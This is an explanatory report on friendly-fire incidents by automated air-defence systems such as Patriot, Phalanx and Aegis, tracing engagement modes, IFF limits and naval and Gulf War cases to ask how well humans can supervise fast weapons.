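# Friendly fire by automated air defences, and what it shows about human supervision of weapons

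## How automated air defences decide to fire, and what a supervisor can do

An automated air-defence system uses radar, computers and missiles or guns to do much of the work of finding, assessing and attacking aircraft and missiles, without a person performing each step. Three American systems appear repeatedly in accounts of accidents. Patriot is a truck-borne missile system that the US Army has operated since the 1980s. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers. Armed forces automate this work because attacks come fast, sometimes from many aircraft or missiles at once. That speed also leaves little time to catch errors, and some errors have led to attacks on the operators' own or allied forces, which soldiers call friendly fire or fratricide. Patriot batteries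 killed three allied airmen this way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace how the operator's job in US Army air defence moved a long way from working the weapon towards watching it. Gun crews once directed massed fire at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. From the mid-1950s the Army needed missiles to stop long-range bombers. Missiles were expensive, so commanders had to choose one unit to fire one or two at each target, while friendly fighters operated in the same airspace. The Army brought in computers to help assign targets to units. Patriot then put some of the decision logic into the weapon itself.

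Under what engineers call supervisory control, a machine acts while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. That person is "on the loop", whereas a person "in the loop" makes all or most of the decisions. Friendly-fire incidents provide evidence from real operations, which laboratory studies cannot, about whether anyone can reliably supervise a fast weapon from on the loop.

### One object, from first echo to impact

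The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01*, an air-defence manual of December 2020, divides an engagement into six actions: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. A Patriot battery does this with a radar, a control station and up to eight launchers, according to the U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2*, an earlier manual. The control station is a closed shelter on a truck, where the crew sits with the weapons control computer. The launchers stand apart and receive commands by fibre-optic cable or radio. A battalion centre, where an officer called the tactical director sits with an assistant, coordinates several batteries. The people who may have to stop a shot therefore judge the target from a screen and from information they receive by voice or data link.

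A Patriot battery's radar searches its sector without anyone pointing it, and picks up an echo when an object enters. People contribute to this step beforehand, when planners choose where to put the battery and which way it should face. That choice matters because the radar doesn't cover the whole horizon. When first detected, the object is only something of possible military interest.

The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, its record of one object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. A track can be false, in which case the crew sees a symbol for an object that is not there. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* that interference produced a false track before the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

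The system then classifies the track, which means judging what kind of object it is. Patriot's computers calculate height, speed and trajectory, compare them with stored criteria and display the result as an icon. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes this process for lay readers. Engineers, not the crew in the shelter, wrote the criteria, perhaps years earlier and for a different war. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry into the first shootdown of 2003, criticises the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar emissions and so threaten the battery. The programmers had based these criteria on the many types of missile available worldwide, which made them broad enough to fit a jet descending to its base.

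Identification determines whose side the object is on. Patriot sorts targets into friendly, hostile and unknown, with the help of coded radio queries explained later in this section. An older U.S. Army manual, reposted in 2016, describes automatic and manual settings for this step, separate from the setting that governs firing. The Army's terms overlap, since *FM 3-01* treats classification as a task within identification and lists nationality among the things that classification establishes. It helps to keep the two apart, because a crew that mistakenly classifies an object as an incoming missile has little reason to ask whose missile it is.

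The computer also works out what the object is heading for and when it will arrive, and assigns a launcher to it. A person or the computer must then decide whether to fire, within the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when and against what a unit may fire. The commanders who can authorise a shot form what the Army calls a kill chain, which for Patriot runs up to the Air Force. Rules that permit self-defence can shorten that chain to the battery alone.

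After launch, the radar picks up the missile and opens a two-way link with it. The computer steers the missile towards the target until the missile's own seeker locks on. Older Patriot missiles explode close to the target, while the newer PAC-3 strikes it directly. The crew then assesses the result and may fire again. Some firing methods use two or more missiles against one target from the start, so a supervisor who changes his mind may have to stop more than one.

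### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Hawley describes Patriot's decision cycle in four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. In the first, the radar detects and classifies the object, and people add outside information and context. In the second, people assess the situation and apply the rules of engagement to judge whether the object is hostile and a valid target. The third stage depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement but fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. At the fourth stage, the operator can still abort the missile in flight in either mode.

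Hawley and his co-authors reproduce the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. Patriot's semi-automatic mode best fits the fifth step, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Its automatic mode best fits the sixth, where the operator has a limited time to veto. That one step changes what happens when an operator is distracted, confused or still thinking. Patriot does not fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires once the time to veto runs out.

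But semi-automatic mode does not by itself protect against a bad track. It uses the same radar and stored criteria as automatic mode. An operator must act before the missile is launched, but one who approves whatever appears on the screen without examining it will approve the error too.

Sheridan distinguishes sharing control, where a person and a computer handle different parts of a task at the same time, from trading control, where one hands over to the other. Hawley and his colleagues count a Patriot operator's switch to automatic mode as a trade. Hawley later complained that the trade is nearly total. Automatic mode, which engineers adapted from a system for nuclear war, lets the crew halt the engagement process but gives them few "decision leverage points", places where they can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

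Some targets leave no choice but to use automatic mode. Hawley considers ballistic-missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to take direct part in each one, and he thinks operators who supervise too closely during a mass attack could be overwhelmed. He does not oppose highly automated defence, but he objects to using a mode built for missile attacks when friendly aircraft are flying and many tracks are ambiguous.

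Crews on ships also choose between automatic and manual firing. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as automatically detecting, evaluating, tracking and engaging targets, then assessing whether it has killed them. In manual mode, the computer displays a recommendation and an operator fires the gun. The operator can override an automatic engagement to break it off, but cannot abort a shell after firing, whereas a Patriot crew can abort a missile. Aegis controls longer-range missiles and gives the crew a wider range of settings, from firing only on an operator's order to firing automatically at tracks that meet conditions the crew has entered beforehand. Because "automatic" covers such different arrangements, the word alone does not show how much a crew could have done.

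### What an IFF reply proves

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. The equipment treats a correct reply as proof that the aircraft is friendly. It works in several modes, singly or in parallel. Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq in 2003, is an unencrypted code. The lack of encryption makes it easy to use, but also means that an enemy who learned the code could copy it. Mode 4 encrypts the exchange, and its users changed the code once a day.

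Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, has stronger encryption and modern signal processing. Aviation Today (2019) reported that the US National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO required the switch from Mode 4 by 30 June 2020. RTX, which makes IFF equipment, says the responsible US office stopped generating Mode 4 keys that month.

None of these modes can establish that an aircraft is an enemy. The clearest example is the Stinger, a small missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2*, its IFF set classifies aircraft as friendly or unknown, never as hostile. In the version that the U.S. Army's *FM 44-46* covers, the gunner hears the result as tones. A correct Mode 4 reply means a positive friend. Without one, the set tries again in Mode 3, which civil air traffic control also uses, so a reply there means only a possible friend. A wrong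 reply, or none, produces a string of short beeps, which means the aircraft is unknown.

An aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF query may be an enemy, a neutral with no military transponder, or a friend whose transponder is off or broken. The fault may also lie with the battery sending the query. In the Tornado case, the inquiry concluded that the jet's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had also never loaded the Mode 1 codes.

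The chance that a silent track is hostile depends on how many friends and enemies are flying. If, for illustration, there were 500 friendly flights, one in a hundred with a dead transponder, and two enemy missiles, seven tracks would be silent. Five of those would be friendly, even though 99% of friendly transponders work. If enemies were rarer, an even larger share of silent tracks would be friendly.

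In 2003, Patriot's software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for recognising a hostile missile. The criterion is sensible in itself, because missiles carry no transponder. But a crew that sees a missile symbol, checks for a reply and gets none may think the check has confirmed the symbol, even though the software had already counted the missing reply as evidence of a missile.

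Mode 5 addresses part of this problem with a feature called lethal interrogation. Just before firing, the weapon's operators send a last query, which can draw a reply from a friendly aircraft whose transponder is in standby, but not from one whose transponder has lost power. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, described the feature in *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, part of its report for fiscal year 2014, after a large exercise off the US East Coast in June 2013. Many aircraft and radars worked together well, but the testers found that Patriot and Aegis both needed to improve their ability to use lethal interrogation fully. Aegis could not join the exercise on time because the published start-up instructions for its Mode 5 equipment were wrong. The services planned upgrades over the following years, so these results date from an early stage.

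### What a supervisor needs

To prevent a wrong shot, a supervisor needs time, information independent of the faulty source, a way to stop the engagement, and enough skill to doubt the machine. Any one of these can be missing even when the other three are present.

The inquiry estimated that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Waiting would have given them longer to think, and the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Operators also can't spend the whole minute thinking. Hawley cites considerable evidence that they notice an abnormality later and take longer to regain control when automation has relieved them of active work.

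More time is of little use to a crew that has no new information. Two screens fed by one radar are a single source, and so are a missile symbol and the missing reply that helped to produce it. Independent information might come from another radar, from headquarters, or from knowledge of the routes that returning aircraft follow. The Tornado battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the battery reached its battalion through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that this isolation was more general. MIT Technology Review quotes it as concluding that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone".

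Ways to stop a shot include withholding approval, halting an automatic engagement and, with some weapons, aborting a missile in flight. Patriot's radar supports its missile after launch, whereas a Stinger guides itself with no further input from the gunner. Such controls are little help to an operator who lacks the authority to use them or has lost track of the system's mode.

Supervising an automated system takes skill. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, argues that supervision is effective only when soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decisions, and that uncritically accepting the machine's recommendations does not count. To meet that standard, operators need situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. They must also know how the system reaches its results,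 so that they can recognise the cases it handles badly. Without training in these skills, they are prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

A supervisor can also err by holding fire against a real missile, which can then kill the crew and the people they protect. The task is to stop the wrong shots and allow the right ones, often on the same kind of evidence, and a crew can't do that by treating every shot the same way.

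### Which incidents count

The main cases in this report are incidents in which an automated system classified or engaged a target and friendly forces were hit or nearly hit. Near misses count because luck is often all that separates them from losses. The main cases exclude airliners shot down by air defences, mistakes by the crews of piloted aircraft, and attacks that a defence failed to stop. Some of these are still relevant to supervision, so the report includes them, labelled as comparison cases.

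The public record is incomplete. Hawley takes some of his phrases about the 2003 shootdowns from inquiry reports that remain classified, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is also classified. The test office put the details of Patriot's and Aegis's IFF deficiencies in a classified assessment. John Pike, who directed the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that the unclassified material on Patriot was "pretty vague".

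The record also covers accidents involving the United States and its allies far better than anyone else's, which probably reflects what governments publish more than how often each country's weapons err. When a crew doubts its screen and holds fire, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry, so such cases rarely enter the record. The known cases are therefore much better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails.

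## Ships' guns and missiles, 1987 to 1996

The earliest cases come from warships, whose crews have very little time to react. The first missile to hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987 was in the air for about two minutes, and the Phalanx gun deals only with the last part of such a flight. A crew can set the gun to fire two seconds after it detects a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The gun fires about 50 rounds a second.

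Five incidents between 1987 and 1996 involved four different failures. The crew of USS Stark left the gun in stand-by as Iraqi missiles approached. The crew of USS Vincennes misread correct data and shot down an airliner. The guns on USS El Paso and USS Jarrett apparently fired at objects that met their criteria for a target, with a friendly ship behind them. The gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri locked on to an aircraft instead of the target it was towing. The last three incidents were friendly fire, and Stark and Vincennes are included for comparison.

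### USS Stark, 17 May 1987 (comparison case)

Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at it. Thirty-seven sailors died, and the Los Angeles Times's *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* put the number of wounded at 21. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal inquiry. The U.S. Navy (2018) supplied a copy of his report under a freedom-of-information request with his opinions blacked out, but much of the factual narrative is legible.

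Stark's crew had a good deal of warning. A radar plane had detected the Mirage, and another American warship, USS Coontz, kept reporting its position over a radio circuit they could hear. At about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the combat information centre, to watch the aircraft closely. Stark's own radar found it at about 21:01. The inquiry reconstructed the next eight minutes from testimony and radio recordings.

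| Time | The Mirage and its missiles | Stark's crew |
|---|---|---|
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles away | A radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer answers "No, wait". |
| 21:05 | Turns towards Stark, about 32.5 nautical miles away | Nobody in the combat information centre notices the turn. |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile | The tactical action officer sees the turn, tries to reach the captain and orders warnings. A lookout reports a bright light on the horizon. |
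| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | An operator radios two warnings. A sailor goes up on deck to arm the decoy launchers. |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | A technician locks a fire-control radar on to the aircraft. The lookout's shout of an inbound missile never reaches the tactical action officer. |

Nobody was at the Phalanx console during this time. The operator had left at about 20:50 to go to the toilet, with permission from the senior fire-control technician but without telling the tactical action officer. Sharp found that the gun stayed in stand-by for the whole attack. The weapons control officer's post was also unstaffed until after the first launch. The officer who came to take it had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get up from the seat.

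Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times's *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Unnamed officials told the same newspaper, in *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, that even in manual the gun should have sounded an alarm, and that they found its silence troubling. If Sharp was right that the gun was in stand-by, which is a different setting from manual, that would help explain the silence. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the gun into stand-by only at about 21:08, which would leave its earlier setting unexplained. Sharp's finding deserves more weight because he held formal hearings and cites exhibits for it.

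Automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship. A wrongly connected wire had sometimes made the gun fail one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it in practice for eight weeks. The missiles also came from 30 degrees off the port bow, and frigates of this class carry Phalanx towards the stern, where the superstructure blocks part of its view forward. Stark held its course instead of turning to give its weapons a clear line of fire. Sharp nevertheless concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship before the first hit if the crew had used it properly. That conclusion is missing from the released copy, but the Los Angeles Times's *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quoted it.

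A supervisor could have prevented at least some of the harm, but by starting an engagement rather than stopping one. The crew had eight minutes from their own first radar contact and about four from the Mirage's turn, which was enough time to man the consoles, turn the ship and switch on the gun. They didn't use that time because they did not believe they were in danger. The tactical action officer gave little or no credence to the possibility of an Iraqi attack, even though intelligence briefings had warned of indiscriminate attacks and he was tracking an aircraft that could carry Exocets. The captain thought the ship's state of readiness was "yellow", while the watch thought it was "white". The second-in-command stood in the room for about five minutes before the impact without finding out what was going on.

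### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988 (comparison case, civilian victims)

Less than fourteen months later, in the same waters, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when it fired two Standard missiles at an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. In his endorsement of the inquiry report, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited the attack on Stark as part of the background (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1988). Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, had good reason to fear an air attack, and he knew that Stark's crew had waited and been hit.

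Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He had unusually good evidence. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* explains that magnetic tapes on Vincennes had stored the signals that the Aegis radar and its computers received and processed, so investigators could compare the crew's account with the ship's data. Records and testimony from another American warship, USS Sides, matched the tapes on the flight path and the transponder code.

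The data showed an ordinary flight by the Airbus, which took off at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared, and climbed steadily inside a civilian air corridor. Its transponder sent the same civil code, 6760 in Mode 3, throughout.

The crew, however, told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship at the speed of a fighter. The Navy first estimated its speed at 450 knots, but the tapes showed that the Airbus was flying far slower, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. An operator also reported a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The tapes held no such reply from the airliner. Investigators thought the operator might have left his IFF equipment reading signals from the airfield after the airliner had flown on, so that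 he picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground instead.

A stray reply could explain why the crew first mistook the airliner for a fighter, but not why they then thought it was descending when it was climbing. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The crew were under fire and already believed that an F-14 had begun to attack, so they fitted later readings to what they expected it to do. They reported the descent without intending to deceive the captain.

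The tapes show that the radar measured the airliner correctly, but the measurement could be hard to read on the display. The display gave the height as a number, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember the last number and compare it with the new one. The press largely treated the question as a choice between blaming the crew and blaming the computer, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* took the leaked findings as clearing Aegis. But Crowe himself recommended that the Navy look at showing "ascending" or "descending" directly on the large screens, which would make little sense if the crew were the only problem.

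A person had to order Aegis to fire, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and Rogers had full authority to refuse. According to the inquiry, he decided to engage about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat, which is much longer than the Patriot crew had in the Tornado case. That was enough time for someone to read out the height twice, which would have revealed the climb. A supervisor could therefore have stopped the launch using information already in the room. But Rogers was fighting a surface battle and relied on what others told him aloud, so he approved the launch based on a false description of the aircraft.

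### USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima, 11 October 1989

The first of the friendly-fire cases happened on Wednesday, 11 October, during an exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Shells or fragments from the Phalanx on the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso hit two men on the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima. Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, Iwo Jima's navigator, died, and the other man survived. Later lists often wrongly date the accident to 10 October.

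The usual explanation is that El Paso's gun hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea, with Iwo Jima beyond it. This is plausible, but the public evidence is thin because it comes from later retellings. In the first days, the Navy spoke only of unidentified objects from the gun.

The way Phalanx chooses its targets can lead it to keep firing at a drone it has already hit. The gun has no IFF equipment. Its computer uses radar data to check whether an object is coming closer, whether its speed falls within set limits and whether its path could bring it into the ship. A drone that has lost a wing may still pass all of these tests. Shooting at a falling wreck can make sense. The first Exocet to hit Stark did not explode, yet it did more damage than the second because it carried burning propellant further into the hull. A gun that stopped firing at the first hit would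 leave its ship open to that kind of damage. But none of the tests takes account of what lies behind the target, and shells that miss or pass through it keep going.

The controls allowed an operator to stop the second burst, and holding fire would have done no harm because the drone was not a weapon. But he would have had to see that the drone was finished, realise that the gun was still treating it as a threat, and act, all within a few seconds. An operator who expected the gun to re-engage might have managed this, but one who did not would have heard the burst before he could stop it. The better opportunity came before the exercise, when its planners could have kept Iwo Jima out of the line of fire.

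### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 25 February 1991

In the last days of the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling the Iraqi-held coast, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles off its port side. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

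The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of its investigation into soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium, describes the damage. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four shells had hit the ship. By then they had lost most of their energy, and all but one bounced off, leaving dents. The other went through thin metal and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

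Accounts differ on when this happened, and they lead to different judgements about the crews. The Pentagon's page places the burst during a real attack, in which Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two separate alarms. At 04:52, Iraq launched two Silkworms. One soon fell into the sea, and Gloucester destroyed the other, while Jarrett was too far away to use its gun. That afternoon, after Gloucester had left, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a probable missile. Missouri released chaff, which fell between it and Jarrett, and Jarrett's gun was already in automatic mode.

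The War Zone's sequence is more convincing because it accounts for the ships' positions and explains why Jarrett did not fire in the morning. The Pentagon's page covers the whole incident in a paragraph and is mainly about what the shells were made of. If The War Zone is right, there was no missile when Jarrett fired. In that account, one crew mistook a plume of smoke for a missile, a second ship's crew responded correctly to the warning, and Jarrett's gun fired at what the second ship had launched.

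The public record does not establish whether the gun was faulty. The Pentagon's page states that it "malfunctioned", but introduces the event with the words "for some reason", which an investigator would be unlikely to use for a known fault. Chaff mostly drifts, so a gun that tests for speed ought to reject it, which favours a malfunction. But chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, and The War Zone reports only that the gun locked on and fired. Either way, the gun's rule for choosing a target did not make it check for a battleship on the far side of the chaff.

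Jarrett's crew had almost no chance to stop the burst once the gun had locked on. Even an operator who reacted within one second would have let it fire about 50 shells. The crew did have an earlier choice about when to switch the gun to automatic. Missouri's crew had kept the battleship's own four Phalanx guns in stand-by until the morning's missile was on its way, then switched them to automatic, and the guns did not fire. Jarrett's gun was already in automatic before the afternoon alarm, with a large friendly ship nearby that might release chaff at any moment. This made sense if a missile could arrive without warning, and the attack on Stark had shown what could happen to a ship whose gun was not ready. But it also meant that, in practice, the crew could not stop the gun from firing at chaff unless they knew about the chaff before the gun detected it.

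### Yugiri and the A-6E Intruder, 4 June 1996

Five years later, Yugiri's Phalanx shot down an American A-6E Intruder attack aircraft during RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise, roughly 1,500 to 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target past the ship for gunnery practice. The pilot, Lieutenant Commander William Royster, and his bombardier-navigator, Lieutenant Keith Douglas, ejected, and Yugiri's crew picked them up within minutes. Royster needed surgery for cuts to his face, while Douglas had only grazes. It was 19:15 on Monday 3 June in Hawaii and 16:15 on Tuesday 4 June where the ship was, which is why news reports differ on the day.

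The exercise was meant to test how quickly the crew could respond to an air threat. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew had to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire live ammunition at the target. The target was about six feet long and made of radar-reflective material so that the gun could lock on to it easily. The jet was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots in clear weather.

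The time the crew had depends on the length of the cable towing the target, and officials gave very different figures. The Americans said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet. Toshinori Yanagiya, who was responsible for training at the Japanese defence ministry, told Reuters that the cable was only 100 metres long. At 340 knots, a target 2.5 miles back would pass about 25 seconds after the jet, which is ample time to let the jet go by before giving the gun permission to fire. With 100 metres of cable, the gap would be little more than half a second, too short for any operator to use. Such a short cable would have made the exercise itself extremely dangerous, which is a reason to prefer the American figure. The Associated Press also reported at the time that the cable was at least two miles long.

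Japanese officials first suspected a mechanical fault and said that the gun's programming was supposed to prevent it from shooting down the plane. But the official investigation's findings, which Japan released on 23 October, blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain, according to the Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Later accounts add that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early.

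Yugiri is therefore the clearest naval friendly-fire case on the question of supervision. If the long cable is the right one, a person could have prevented the shot simply by waiting. The two officers were blamed, but the gun also contributed. Its radar faced two objects on the same path and at the same speed, and the aircraft was larger and arrived first. Without IFF, the gun could not distinguish the crewed aircraft from the target. The safety of the exercise depended entirely on when a person gave permission to fire, and the drill rewarded the crew for giving it quickly.

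Later versions of Phalanx carry infrared and electro-optical cameras aligned with the gun, which Yugiri's crew did not have. The War Zone describes the cameras as a useful way to tell friend from foe by eye. They do not depend on the radar, and a picture of an Intruder is hard to mistake for a strip of reflective material, but the operator still has to look at the picture before the gun fires.

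## Patriot from its design to the three incidents of 2003

A Phalanx crew has seconds to stop a mistaken shot. A Patriot crew usually has more time because the system fires at much longer range, and in semi-automatic mode the crew can withhold approval to fire. Patriot batteries still shot down two allied jets eleven days apart in 2003, and between the two shootdowns an American pilot fired on a battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. Part of the explanation lies in the origin of the automatic mode, long before the war.

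### A mode taken from Safeguard

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first American ballistic missile defence to enter service. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s and then traded it away in an early arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union. Once someone authorised it to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a country would accept a high risk of error.

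Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley, who worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s, calls its logic "brittle" in that setting, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way of fighting. The early studies suggested it was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in January 1984, crews had guidance not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergencies. The only evidence for the link to Safeguard is one engineer's remark, which Hawley published decades later, but Hawley was close to the programme at the time and had no obvious reason to invent it.

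### False targets in 1991

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which it had not originally been designed to do. The upgraded system was first used in combat in January 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Crews used the automatic mode that the original guidance had ruled out, because a Scud left too little time for a person to take part in each step.

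Patriot soon fired at targets that did not exist. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, the radars picked up stray signals from American radar planes, jamming equipment on fighters, airport radars and communications systems. The back of the radar unit was open to such signals, and flaws in the software let the computer process them as targets. The department counted 20 false detections, beginning on 18 January. Batteries fired at some of them, launching 22 missiles by one count and 24 by another. In this early phase, computers directed the response and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire.

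The false target of 18 January shows that such a mistake was hard to recognise even afterwards. Iraq did not fire a ballistic missile at the Dhahran area until two days later, yet the Army credited a Patriot battery there with its first successful Scud intercept. One Army unit reported seeing a Scud heading south, and there were three powerful explosions over the air base. Troops put on full chemical protection while a reconnaissance vehicle searched for nerve agents and other poisons, and found none. One chronology attributed the explosions to a friendly aircraft dropping its bombs in a disposal area. The Pentagon's investigators later found only one record from the time that correctly described the reported attack as an error.

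Engineers changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars. Units also moved to manual engagement, in which operators decided when to fire. The Department of Defense found no evidence of shots at false targets after 23 January and tentatively credited the technical fixes. The Department did not say when units moved to manual engagement, so it is impossible to tell from the record how many false shots the operators prevented. Hawley and colleagues, however, describe Patriot as having engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" in both Gulf wars. They may have meant the opening phase, or some units may have gone back to automatic engagement.

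A different software fault caused the war's best-known Patriot failure, which serves here as a comparison because no Patriot fired. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran that had been running continuously for more than 100 hours failed to track an incoming Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to GAO's letter to the congressman who had requested the review.

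Neither problem reduced the Army's confidence for long. Hawley writes that there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode, but no shootdowns. In his view, the Army came home very pleased with Patriot, became complacent and began to rely on automatic mode, which it had once told crews to avoid.

### The warning of 1992

Hawley spent 1992 on a project at Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air-defence school. After reading the research on automation, he concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He argued for caution with the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. To focus those discussions, he wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, which was not published until 2005. When the project ended late in 1992, he moved on to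 other work.

After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. Hawley recalls a senior technical specialist on the investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. The claim is hard to check because the version that Hawley and colleagues published in 2005 discusses the 2003 war, so readers can't tell exactly what he had foreseen in 1992.

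*Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) is firmer evidence. It reports work he did for the Army between October 1992 and September 1993. Hawley already warned there that operators relieved of active work might react too slowly to an abnormal situation and could lose basic skills through lack of practice. He added that the problems caused by poorly designed automation often become most apparent during critical events, when the pace is high. These warnings are about operators of automated systems in general, but they fit what happened to the Patriot crews well. Hawley thought that faster missiles had made computer support essential. He wanted research into how to keep the operator meaningfully involved, not a return to manual control.

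Hawley wrote in 2007 that a series of the Army's own operational tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying tracks before the 2003 incidents. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and training did not cover it, so crews still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. After 1991, the Army also put less experienced people at the consoles and trained them less. The crews of 2003 therefore relied more on the automation than those of 1991 and knew less about where it failed.

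### False missiles before the invasion

Some of those crews discovered the problem in Kuwait. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes what he saw there as a television reporter with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in February 2003, weeks before the invasion. Soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

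Some of the false missile tracks were friendly aircraft, but more often nothing was there. Commanders and soldiers told Riggs they had never seen anything like these tracks before coming to Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports, which he said went to higher command. The battalion commander confronted a Raytheon representative and demanded to know what was wrong. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

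A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion. According to an Army briefing that John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org found on a public Army website, nobody had passed this information to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing it could have minimised the problem. Dennis White, whose son flew one of the two jets that Patriot shot down, said pilots did not know about the false tracks either.

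The crews then had good reason to trust the symbols. On 20 March a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait, and commanders credited it with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. One soldier in the control station told Riggs that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real. If he had acted on that doubt, many people might have died. By the end of the campaign, Patriot had destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and crews had left another six alone because of where they were going to land, according to a Central Command spokeswoman cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

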